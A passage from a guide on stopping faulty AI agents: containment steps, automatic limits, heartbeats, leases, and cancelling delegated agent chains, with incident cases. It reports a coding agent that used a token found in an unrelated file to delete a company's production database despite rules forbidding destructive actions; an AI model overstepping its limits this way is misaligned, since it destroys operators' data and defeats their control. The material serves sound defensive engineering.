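|---|---|---|
| The agent is slow or produces nothing | Pause it | Its access, unused |
| A few of its changes look wrong | Make its database account read-only and block its email | Searches and lists of duplicates |
| Many changes are wrong and nobody knows why | Quarantine it | Nothing, but its files and logs remain |
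| Data or money is leaving the firm, or an outsider may control the agent | Disable its identity, revoke its tokens and freeze its card | Only commands that services have already accepted |

Graduated containment deals well with dependence, because staff can keep using the lists while the deletions stop. It helps less with scattered access, because making an agent read-only requires finding the same accounts as cutting it off completely, and a forgotten key defeats both. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible switches at each layer of an AI system, which is more realistic than aiming for one switch for everything. An operator can also reduce the number of places to search by giving the agent one identity and sending all its calls through one gateway.

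Choosing among several responses also takes time, and the wholesaler loses a customer every four seconds while staff decide. When an agent is doing damage quickly, staff should start with the strongest step they can easily reverse, then restore access as they learn more. The contractor can disable the agent's database account at once and give it read-only access ten minutes later if the problem turns out to be only the rule for deleting customers.

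## Setting automatic limits for actions too fast for people to stop

A stop button or a disabled account helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and some agents finish before anyone can. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who noticed after one minute would have lost more than half of them. Operators of agents this fast need limits that take effect automatically.

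### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

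The agent used a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains, but the token worked for everything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent sent Railway one command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions. When Crane later asked it to explain, it quoted one rule and listed the others it had broken. Crane describes such rules as "advisory, not enforcing."

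Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to particular operations or environments. Railway's Abdelwahab disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane concedes in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* that PocketOS made a mistake by "having a production key on our computer."

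### What Railway recovered and changed

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

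Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

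Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, agree the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But Crane had written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and says he received a reply. Most of the two-day delay therefore seems to have come from getting the right person to start the recovery.

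Other customers could not count on the same result. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any copy survived. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. An operator should rely only on backups that it makes itself or that the supplier promises in writing.

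According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the company has since added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions requested through its programming interface, and the customer can undo a deletion during that time. Previously, only deletions made on Railway's website had this delay. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and is reviewing how it presents the choice of tokens.

Railway's delay applies to deleting whole volumes, but not to deleting the data inside them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad described losing a business's bookings and financial records to a command that ran inside the database. The accepted answer was that the safeguards in the PocketOS case didn't apply. The wholesaler's agent also deletes records from inside the database, so a delay like Railway's would not have saved any of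 its 300 customers' records.

By early May, the chief executive of ServiceNow was using the nine-second deletion at PocketOS to promote a kill switch that can stop any agent in a single action. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports the speech but doesn't mention that the data had already been recovered. The incident is weak support for a kill switch, since nobody could have used one in time.

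### How much an agent does before a stop works

An operator can estimate how many actions an agent will take before a stop works:

actions = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent writes to a database twice a second. Staff need 60 seconds to notice a problem, 120 to decide to stop the agent and 30 to reach the control. If the stop works at once, the agent makes 420 writes in those 210 seconds. The table shows how a token that stays valid for another hour, or a cap on the agent's speed, changes the result.

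| Case | Rate | People's time | Time to take effect | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop works at once | 2 a second | 210 seconds | 0 | 420 |
| Token valid for another hour | 2 a second | 210 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 7,620 |
| Cap on speed | 10 a minute | 210 seconds | 0 | 35 |
| Cap on speed, and token valid for another hour | 10 a minute | 210 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 635 |

Staff respond equally quickly in all four cases. With the hour-long token, about 94% of the writes happen after staff use the control, so responding faster would barely help.

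For the wholesaler, detection took the longest. Its agent deleted 15 customer records a minute, and the office manager noticed after 20 minutes. Noticing after one minute would have saved 285 records, while deciding 30 seconds faster would have saved only seven or eight.

The operator can also base the cap on how much damage it could repair. If the wholesaler's staff could re-enter 20 customer records by hand and would need three and a half minutes to stop the agent, the cap should be 20 / 3.5, rounded down to five deletions a minute. Removing 600 duplicates would then take two hours instead of forty minutes, which hardly matters for a clean-up. But this cap keeps the damage to 20 records only if someone notices the problem within a minute. If nobody notices for twenty minutes, the agent can still delete 100 customer records.

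An automatic limit on the total avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a person reacting in time. If the database rejects every deletion after the twentieth, the damage stops at 20 records even if no one is watching.

The formula counts actions, whatever their size. At PocketOS the number of actions was one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms faced the same problem before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explains how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

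Knight was replacing Power Peg, code in the router that it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. So when orders with the flag reached the eighth server in 2012, the old code kept sending smaller orders to the market after the customer's order was complete.

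Staff had received warnings. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

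In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. At that average pace, its unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

### Restoring an old version while the system runs

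Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly, a natural response when trouble starts just after an update. But the previous version contained the fault, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven working servers began to fail like the eighth.

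An earlier version is safe only if it works with everything that has changed since. Knight misjudged its own software under pressure, and a business that didn't build its agent knows much less about how it works. If the wholesaler's agent starts deleting the wrong customer records after an update and the business restores last month's version, that version might misread a setting or database field added for the update.

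The wholesaler should therefore disconnect the agent before testing the old version on a copy of the data. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### What trading rules require

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, Rule 15c3-5, which the US regulator, the SEC, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million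 in the first case under the rule.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the loss. The SEC found that the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An operator could make the same mistake by testing each of an agent's limits separately without checking what the agent could do that no limit covers.

European Union rules also require a stop that people operate. Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to have "kill functionality," the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. *Emergency Controls*, by the trading software company CQG, describes a page built for this purpose. Users can cancel orders by trader, account or algorithm,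 and the page asks them to confirm first.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders at its request if the firm is technically unable to do so. The equivalent for an agent would be a database host or mail provider that can cancel the agent's waiting commands when the operator is locked out. An operator can ask for this in the contract.

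For agents, the most useful idea is to place the limits at the last point before a command takes effect, which is the tool gateway or the service itself. Knight had controls earlier in its system, but the SEC faulted it for having no adequate ones immediately before orders left for the market.

Trading rules also set limits for the whole firm. If the wholesaler runs three agents and allows each 50 deletions a day, together they can make 150, so it should set one limit on their combined deletions.

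Other parts of the rules fit agents less well. Every trade has a price and a quantity, so a firm can add up its exposure in dollars, but a deleted customer record and a mistaken email have no common unit. Kill functionality cancels only orders that have not yet executed. Most of an agent's commands execute within moments, so for agents the limits applied before a command runs matter more.

### Choosing the limits

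The wholesaler's limits might look like this.

| Limit | Setting | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 5 deletions a minute | Further deletions wait |
| Size of one action | 10 records per command | The database refuses the command |
| Total deletions | 50 a day, for all agents together | Deletions stop until a person resets the count |
| Spending | $20 a day on model use; $100 a month on the agent's card | The model provider or bank refuses further charges |
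| Running time | 30 minutes per run | The harness begins an orderly stop |
| Delay | Deleted records stay recoverable for seven days | The database erases them after the seventh day |

Each of these limits misses some harmful actions. A rate cap doesn't stop a single large action. A cap of five commands a minute would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, and it would also allow one command that deletes 5,000 customers. The database should count records instead of commands and refuse any command that affects too many. Even this wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the storage underneath the database. The only protection against that kind of action is a service that refuses or delays it.

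Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a database tool that blocks the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents. The tool blocks these commands only when it detects that an agent is running them, and Prisma considers this protection insufficient.

A running-time limit ends a loop that would otherwise continue overnight, but it doesn't prevent a trigger from starting a new run a minute later. The wholesaler should also limit the number of runs per day. A spending limit can take effect late if the supplier updates its usage figures only every few hours, so the operator should ask how often the supplier updates them.

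Blocking the product's delete tool may not prevent deletions, because the model can instead request an edit that blanks every field of a record. Limits on the agent's database account are harder to avoid, unless the agent finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

### How long a delay should be

A delay before destructive actions gives people time to notice a mistake, so it should be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. An office that closes at five on Friday and opens at nine on Monday is empty for 64 hours. Under Railway's 48-hour rule, an agent could delete a volume on Friday evening and the data would be gone by Sunday evening. For the wholesaler, a seven-day delay covers a long weekend and gives salespeople a chance to notice that a customer is missing.

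The agent shouldn't be able to erase the data before the delay ends, for example by emptying a trash folder. The deleted data may be unavailable until someone restores it. If Railway had used this delay in April, PocketOS would still have lost its service briefly, but Crane could have undone the deletion himself within minutes.

### Heartbeats

If an ordinary stop signal doesn't reach the agent's controls, the agent keeps running. With a heartbeat, a monitor outside the agent sends a signal at regular intervals, and the gateway refuses the agent's commands once the latest signal is too old.

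For the wholesaler, a small program on the database server could check every 30 seconds that deletions are below the daily limit and that last night's backup exists. If both are true, it records the time. The gateway refuses any command that arrives when the recorded time is more than 60 seconds old. The agent therefore loses its access within a minute if a check fails, the program crashes or the network breaks. In that minute, it could make up to 120 writes at two writes a second, or 15 deletions at the wholesaler's rate.

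The gateway must fail closed, unlike sample code by Hemingway in which the agent checks an external flag before each step but continues if the flag is missing. If the system that stores the flag loses it, the agent keeps running until it reaches a separate limit of 50 steps.

A heartbeat that shows only that the program is running offers little protection. Hemingway retells an account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth thousands of times a day. Every health check was normal, and nobody noticed the problem until someone opened a bill for $47,000. The monitor should measure results, such as how many records have changed or how much money the agent has spent.

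A person can also supply the heartbeat. The agent might stop unless the office manager confirms every hour that its work looks right. But Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny, so after a few weeks the manager may click without looking. Asking the manager to open one deleted record and type the date of that customer's last order would make that harder to do, though it would take longer.

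Heartbeats also cause unnecessary stops, because a brief network fault looks the same as a real problem. If the agent merges records, a lapsed heartbeat should begin an orderly stop before the gateway refuses everything.

An operator who can't add a gateway can set up a slower automatic limit. The IT contractor could schedule the database to disable the agent's account at five every afternoon, and the office manager could turn it back on each morning after looking at the previous day's changes. If the manager is ill, the agent stays off. The midnight run would have to move to the daytime.

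### Slow harm and false alarms

The $47,000 loop cost about $3 a minute, which few per-minute spending caps would catch. A cap of $200 a day would have stopped it in a little over an hour. Daily limits miss slower harm. If the wholesaler's agent wrongly deleted four customer records each working day, it would never reach a daily limit of 50 deletions, and the firm would lose 80 records in 20 working days. Someone has to check a sample of the work to find this kind of error, perhaps ten deleted records a week.

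Lower limits stop more slow harm but also more normal work. If one night in 20 has enough real duplicates to exceed the limit, an agent that deletes duplicate customer records every night will stop about 18 times a year although nothing is wrong. After a few of these stops, someone is likely to raise the limit from 50 to 500, which lets the agent delete ten times as many records at the next real fault.

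The wholesaler can reduce false alarms by recording the agent's normal work for a few weeks before setting the limit. If the busiest ordinary day has 40 deletions, a limit of 50 should rarely stop good work. If it has 400 and the staff could repair only 50, no limit can both allow the normal work and keep mistakes repairable. In that case, before letting the agent run alone, the wholesaler should have it mark records for staff to delete, or make deletions easier to reverse.

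Someone other than the person waiting for the work should approve any increase in the limit and write down the reason. For an unusually large clean-up, a higher limit can apply for one day, after which the limit automatically returns to 50.

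## Stopping agents that have passed work to other agents

Stopping one agent may leave most of a job running, because agents often hand parts of their work to other agents. A delegated chain is a set of agents in which one has passed work, and often access, to others. To stop a chain, an operator has to reach agents it may not know about, some of which may belong to other companies.

### How a delegated chain forms

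Suppose the wholesaler wants its whole database tidied. The office manager gives the job to one agent, the coordinator, which starts three workers, one each for the customer, supplier and product records. Each worker divides its records into quarters and starts a helper for each quarter. One request has produced 1 coordinator, 3 workers and 12 helpers, or 16 agents. If the manager stops only the coordinator, the other 15 may keep going.

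Within one product, the harness starts all of these agents and can keep a list of them. OpenClaw's stop command, for instance, also ends any sub-agents the run has started.

A chain can also include another supplier's agents. The products worker might ask a freight company's agent to book deliveries of the new catalog. That agent runs on the freight company's servers and may pass part of the work to a third company. The wholesaler's harness records only the request it sent and the replies it received.

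An agent can extend a chain by scheduling a job for later. For example, a helper that can't open a supplier's website may schedule another attempt for six the next morning. By then the helper, its worker and the coordinator have all ended, so there is no running agent to pass on a stop command. The new run starts from a saved instruction and credential.

An agent that passes work to another agent usually passes on access too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a chain in which each agent passes on only a subset of its own permissions. A product may instead give every helper agent a copy of the coordinator's credential.

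The form of a helper's access also affects how precisely an operator can revoke it. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes delegation, where a helper keeps its own identity while acting on someone else's behalf, from impersonation, where the database can't tell the helper from whoever it is impersonating. If all 16 agents impersonate the office manager, the IT contractor can't block one faulty helper without blocking the manager too.

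### What survives when only the first agent stops

| What survives | Why it continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Running workers and helpers | Each has its own instructions and its own loop | A stop that reaches each one, or the loss of its access |
| Queued messages | The queue has already accepted them | Clearing the queue, or a service that refuses them |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler starts them even if the agent that created them is gone | Deleting the schedule |
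| Copied credentials | Services still accept them | Revoking them where they were issued |
| Tasks at another company | That company's agent runs on its own servers | The other company |

The coordinator may also hold the only list of the work it gave out. If the manager shuts down the coordinator before anyone saves that list, staff have to find the other 15 agents by looking for their effects.

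### Sending a cancel message down the chain

The most obvious method is to cancel the coordinator and have the cancel message passed down from agent to agent. Each agent's harness has to receive the message, look up which agents it started, forward the message to them and end its own work. If the customers worker has crashed, its four helpers never receive the message.

A cancel becomes less reliable with each agent it has to pass through. Suppose each harness handles a cancel correctly 95% of the time. A helper stops only if the coordinator, its worker and the helper itself all handle it correctly, which has about an 86% chance of happening (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). On average, between one and two of the twelve helpers would keep running.

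A cancel command can also arrive but fail to prevent an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Without using a language model, a small program started a tool, cancelled the run and recorded whether the tool's action still took place. In all six frameworks, at least one way of running the tool let the action take effect after the run appeared to be cancelled.

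In the five Python frameworks, the failure occurred when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that the cancellation didn't interrupt. Three of those frameworks stopped the same tool cleanly when its code allowed interruption. An operator can't tell from a cancel button whether the tool can be interrupted. Khan considers the damage limited to one action already in progress. That is tolerable for a single agent, but 16 agents could each leave an action running.

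Pausing has a similar weakness. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, while one branch waited for approval, an action on a parallel branch of the same step went ahead. Khan then ran live models on tasks chosen to provoke this, and it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly made their changes one at a time, so the problem is probably rarer in ordinary use. Still, while the customers worker waits for the office manager's approval, the manager shouldn't assume that the suppliers worker is waiting too.

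### Whether the receiver has to obey

Much of the work that agents hand off goes through two public standards. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to pass tasks to other agents, including those of other companies. Neither standard requires the receiver to stop work when asked. In both, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

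| Type of work | What the receiver does on a cancel | What the rules still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP request | Should stop the work | Ignoring the cancel if the request can't be cancelled |
| Long-running MCP task | Must acknowledge the cancel | Finishing the work anyway |
| A2A task | Attempts to cancel and returns the task's current state | Failing to cancel it |

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires that when an agent reaches a tool over the web, the server treat a broken connection as a cancellation of an ordinary request. An operator who cuts the agent's network connection therefore also cancels these requests, but the server is no more strictly required to stop than if it had received a cancellation message.

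The rules for cancelling long-running tasks are weaker. For these tasks, the server returns an ID, and the agent checks back later for the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". After acknowledging a cancel, it may still list the task as working and later as completed. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* similarly says of cancellation that "success is not guaranteed".

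Such loose rules have good reasons behind them. A cancel may arrive after the work has finished, and no message can recall a payment that the bank has accepted. Zhu and Wang note that the effect of a cancel depends on the stage of the task. The receiver can often just discard a task that has only been proposed. Once it has accepted the task, there may be entries in a queue, and once the work is under way, the agent may have given credentials to others.

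Silence after a cancel is poor evidence that the work has stopped. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server shouldn't reply to an ordinary request after it has been cancelled. MCP's *Cancellation* page for Ruby programmers explains that the software withholds the reply but doesn't force the tool to end. The tool has to check for the cancel itself, and if it never does, it can finish its work while the agent that called it receives nothing. Google Cloud's *Method* page on the A2A cancel function likewise says only that, if the agent supports cancelling, there should be no more updates about the task.

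A final status is better evidence that a task has stopped, so the harness should keep checking until it gets one. A2A's final states are completed, failed, canceled and rejected. But MCP allows a harness to delete its record of a task as soon as it has sent the cancel, and without the task ID it can't check again. It can't get a list of tasks from the server either, because MCP's July 2026 revision removed that function, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A still has one, but it lists only the tasks visible to the requesting account. Before buying a product, an operator should find out whether it keeps task IDs after a cancel and where staff can see them.

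Even a status of "canceled" applies only to the task itself. Zhu and Wang note that other tasks that arose from it may still be able to act.

### Access that ends when the parent's does

An operator can avoid depending on every agent in the chain by cutting off access at the services the agents use. However, standard token exchange does not guarantee that revoking the coordinator's access will end all access that came from it. The coordinator presents its token to an authorization server, which issues another token for the worker. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a "one-time event" that creates no tight link between the two tokens. Some systems also revoke the newer token, but the standard leaves this to whoever builds them. If the contractor revokes only the coordinator's token, the workers and helpers may still have 15 valid tokens among them.

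A stronger design checks the whole chain on every request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions along the chain, so an agent may do only what it and every agent above it are currently allowed to do. Suppose the coordinator can read, edit and delete records, while a worker and its helper can read and edit them. If the contractor takes away the coordinator's permission to edit, the helper can only read, although nobody has changed the helper's own settings. If the coordinator loses all its permissions, so do all 15 agents below it. Tallam has built and measured the part that makes these decisions, but has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

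For this to work, the database must be able to identify the agents in the chain. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no widely deployed token format carried a chain that a service could verify cryptographically. The token-exchange standard has a field that can list the chain, but whether a token includes it depends on the authorization server. An operator should therefore ask the supplier whether revoking the first agent's access also cuts off the agents it started, then test the answer on a copy of the data.

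*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it has. It also recommends time limits on delegated access and would let operators cap the length of a delegation chain. A cap of two levels below the coordinator would allow the wholesaler's workers and helpers but stop the helpers from starting more agents.

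*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) warns that separate checks may require agents to sign in at each service, which slows their work. If the 15 workers and helpers each used three services, that could mean 45 sign-ins. For a small firm, limiting the number of helpers may be the simplest solution.

Revoking everything below the coordinator can also be too broad. Suppose one address-checking agent serves both the clean-up and the firm's invoicing. If the contractor disables it, invoicing stops, but if it keeps running, it may finish clean-up work using its invoicing access. Zhu and Wang would let such an agent continue only after it switches explicitly to permission that doesn't depend on the cancelled job. *VERA* (2026) addresses the same problem by revoking the link between two agents instead of either agent's identity. A firm without such software can give a shared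 agent a different credential for each job, so that it can cancel one without affecting the others.

An operator can also limit a whole chain of agents to read-only access. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the full authority delegated to an agent from the part it can currently use. The wholesaler could therefore make all 16 agents read-only without revoking any of that authority.

### Leases that agents have to renew

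A lease is permission that expires unless something renews it. If a helper's access is leased, an operator can cut it off without finding the helper.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a scheme in which an agent keeps its access only while it receives regular proof that its parent is still running. If the parent stops, the agents below it lose access after a limited time.

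The limit grows with the depth of the chain. Suppose all leases last 60 seconds, the coordinator renews the workers' leases, and each worker renews its helpers' leases. The manager stops the coordinator at 2:20:00. In the worst case:

1. The coordinator renewed a worker's lease just before it stopped, so the worker has access until 2:21:00.
2. The worker renews a helper's lease just before 2:21:00, so the helper has access until 2:22:00.

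The last helper may therefore run for 120 seconds. The longest delay is the length of the lease multiplied by the number of levels below the agent that stopped. A chain with five levels below that agent could continue for five minutes.

If one root service issues every lease, a stop takes at most 60 seconds at any depth. The operator tells the root to stop renewing leases for the job, and the newest lease runs out a minute later. The table assumes each helper deletes one record every four seconds.

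| Arrangement | Last worker loses access | Last helper loses access | Most deletions by the 12 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent renews the level below | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 360 |
| The same, but no lease can outlast the parent's | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 |
| One root renews every lease | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 |

If the manager stops the coordinator but forgets to cancel the job at the root, a root service keeps renewing the other 15 leases. Leases that depend on a parent expire without that extra step, but a coordinator that is still running but making mistakes will keep renewing them.

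Shorter leases reduce the damage. With ten-second leases, a root service would limit the helpers to about 30 deletions instead of 180, but a network fault longer than ten seconds would cut off the whole chain. The service that carries out the action also has to check the lease. If only the helper's harness checks it, the limit depends on software that may be at fault, and a queued message may take effect long after the lease expires.

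### Version numbers for cancelled runs

Version numbers can close the gap that a lease leaves, and are one way to build the "fence" that Zhu and Wang propose. For the wholesaler, they could work as follows:

1. The gateway in front of the database assigns number 41 to the clean-up run and links every credential for that run to it.
2. Every command from the 16 agents carries the number 41, as does every message they put in a queue.
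3. To stop the run, the operator marks number 41 as cancelled.
4. The gateway refuses any later command with that number, even one that has been in a queue for an hour.

The gateway should get the run number from the agent's credential, so that an agent can't choose a new one. Scheduled jobs also have to keep the original run number. If a scheduled retry starts under a new number, the gateway will accept it even if the operator has stopped the original run.

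Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, apply version numbers inside the software that runs the model. Their system, RETIRE, modifies vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. When a user changes an agent's instructions, the harness normally aborts the old request and sends a new one. The processors may still be working on the old request, and some of its text may already be waiting for delivery. RETIRE first raises the version number, then discards anything with the old number, checking again at delivery. The new request can start before the system has finished cleaning up after the old one.

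The researchers replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of a coding agent's records, using a standard prompt in place of the original text. In those two minutes, users or events interrupted three jobs 24 times.

| Result, median of three trials | Ordinary abort and restart | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final versions that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
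| Time to clean up old work | Not finished after 180 seconds | About 1 millisecond |

A token here is a piece of text, often part of a word, not an access token. In normal, uninterrupted use, the extra checks slowed the model by about 1%.

RETIRE could prevent a cancelled helper from receiving new instructions from its model, but it doesn't control tools, and Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to the harness. Their results also concern replacing one plan with another, not shutting down a chain of 16 agents. If the model is hosted, only the company running it can install RETIRE, so the operator can't.

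Khan's SoundGate puts a comparable check at the tools. Every action must pass through a separate program, which refuses anything from a cancelled run, including actions from a leftover process still running after the cancellation. In Khan's tests, it blocked every failure found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. Like any gateway, it misses tools that aren't connected to it, but Khan showed that if a tool's other network connections are blocked, forgetting to connect it to the gateway causes a visible failure. In a chain of agents, every helper must carry the original run's number, or the gate will treat its work as a separate job.

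### The order of work

An operator facing a faulty chain should work in this order:

1. Block new delegation.
2. Revoke access at the root.
3. Cancel downwards.
4. Reconcile the list of agents with observed activity.

The contractor first blocks new delegation, because otherwise the chain of agents may grow faster than staff can stop it. To do this, the contractor turns off the settings that let agents start sub-agents, create scheduled jobs and send tasks to other companies. The contractor also saves the current list of agents and task IDs. If the product has no such settings, the contractor should save the list only if it's immediately available, then go straight to the agent at the root of the chain.

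The root is the source of all the agents' access, such as the service that issues the leases, the run number at the gateway, or the one database account that every agent shares. Revoking it contains the agents that nobody has found yet. It may also leave some merges half finished, so staff will need to look for them afterwards. The operator should keep a separate account for sending cancel requests. An A2A server must reject requests with invalid credentials. If only the coordinator's account could see a task at the freight company, revoking that account may therefore leave the wholesaler unable to cancel the task or check its status.

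The operator then sends cancel commands to the coordinator, the workers and finally the helpers. If the operator started with the helpers, a worker that was still running might treat each loss as a failure and start a replacement. Where possible, the operator should send the commands directly to all 16 agents, so that one crashed worker doesn't block the command to its four helpers.

In the last step, staff compare the saved list with records that the agents don't write. At the wholesaler, they might find this:

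| Record | What it shows | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | All 16 agents ended | The product believes the job is over |
| Database history | An edit from a helper's account three minutes after the cut | A queued command, or a token the database still accepts |
| Mail server | A new message from an address no listed agent uses | A copied password or an agent missing from the list |
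| Model provider's usage page | Usage still rising | At least one agent is still running |
| Scheduler | A retry at six tomorrow morning | The chain will start again unless someone deletes it |

Work can remain even when both queues are reported empty. In Zhu and Wang's example, one provider checks its outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, but the message is still in transit. Staff should match each message sent with one received, or at least check both queues again later. If leases last 60 seconds and parents renew them, staff should also wait more than two minutes before treating a quiet database as a sign that work has stopped.

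### When the chain leaves the organization

Suppose the freight company's agent has accepted a task to book 40 deliveries and has made 25 bookings when the wholesaler asks it to cancel. Under A2A, the agent has to try to cancel the task, but the other 15 bookings may still go ahead. Ending the task also doesn't undo the 25 existing bookings.

The wholesaler can act alone on anything it owns. It can revoke the freight company's access to its database, refuse further messages and cancel any credential it issued. It can also set an end time on that access before sending the task. None of this stops an agent on another company's servers from using information it already has or spending money through its own accounts.

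The wholesaler also can't expect to see inside the other agent. A2A lets agents work together without sharing their internal state, memory or tools. This protects each company's secrets but hides any subcontractors from the customer. Zhu and Wang conclude that if an outside service offers no reliable way to check its status, block its actions, let its permission expire or obtain a final receipt, nobody can prove that the work has stopped.

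The operator can ask for more in a contract, though the other company may refuse. Useful terms would require it to:

- attempt a cancel within a stated number of minutes and report the final status of each task
- pass the cancel to any agent or company to which it has given part of the work
- get permission before delegating further, or limit the number of further steps
- let its permission to do the work expire at an agreed time
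- provide a telephone number for cancels that the software doesn't answer

A small wholesaler probably won't get all five from a large freight company, but it can reduce its exposure by sending smaller tasks. If it asks for five bookings at a time and checks each group before sending the next, an ignored cancellation can lead to at most five unwanted bookings.

Both companies should also check which version of the protocol they use. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* describe the August 2026 move from A2A 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 as a breaking change, meaning that software written for the old version may not work with the new one. After any such update, the companies should send a test task and cancel it to check that the cancel function still works.

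## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Stopping a chain of agents does not undo what they have already done. To undo an action, an operator usually needs something that existed before the agent acted, such as a saved copy of the data or a delay before a deletion became final. Wang and colleagues conclude from their incidents that nobody can add an undo function afterwards, because the action may have destroyed what the undo would need. An operator should therefore sort an agent's possible actions by whether they can be undone, and decide before deployment which ones the agent may take on its own.

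### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for returning something to exactly its earlier state:

- Someone saved the earlier state in full.
- The operator can write it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Whether a wrong deletion meets the three conditions depends on how the wholesaler's database is set up. If deleted customers stay in a trash folder for seven days and the office manager can restore them, the deletion meets all three. If the only copy is last night's backup and only the IT contractor can restore it, the deletion doesn't meet the second. If the agent has also sent the customer a farewell note, restoring the record doesn't remove the note from the customer's inbox.

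Three of the incidents in Wang and colleagues' study went wrong in different ways. In two of them, the original accounts show that the owners recovered or still had most of their files.

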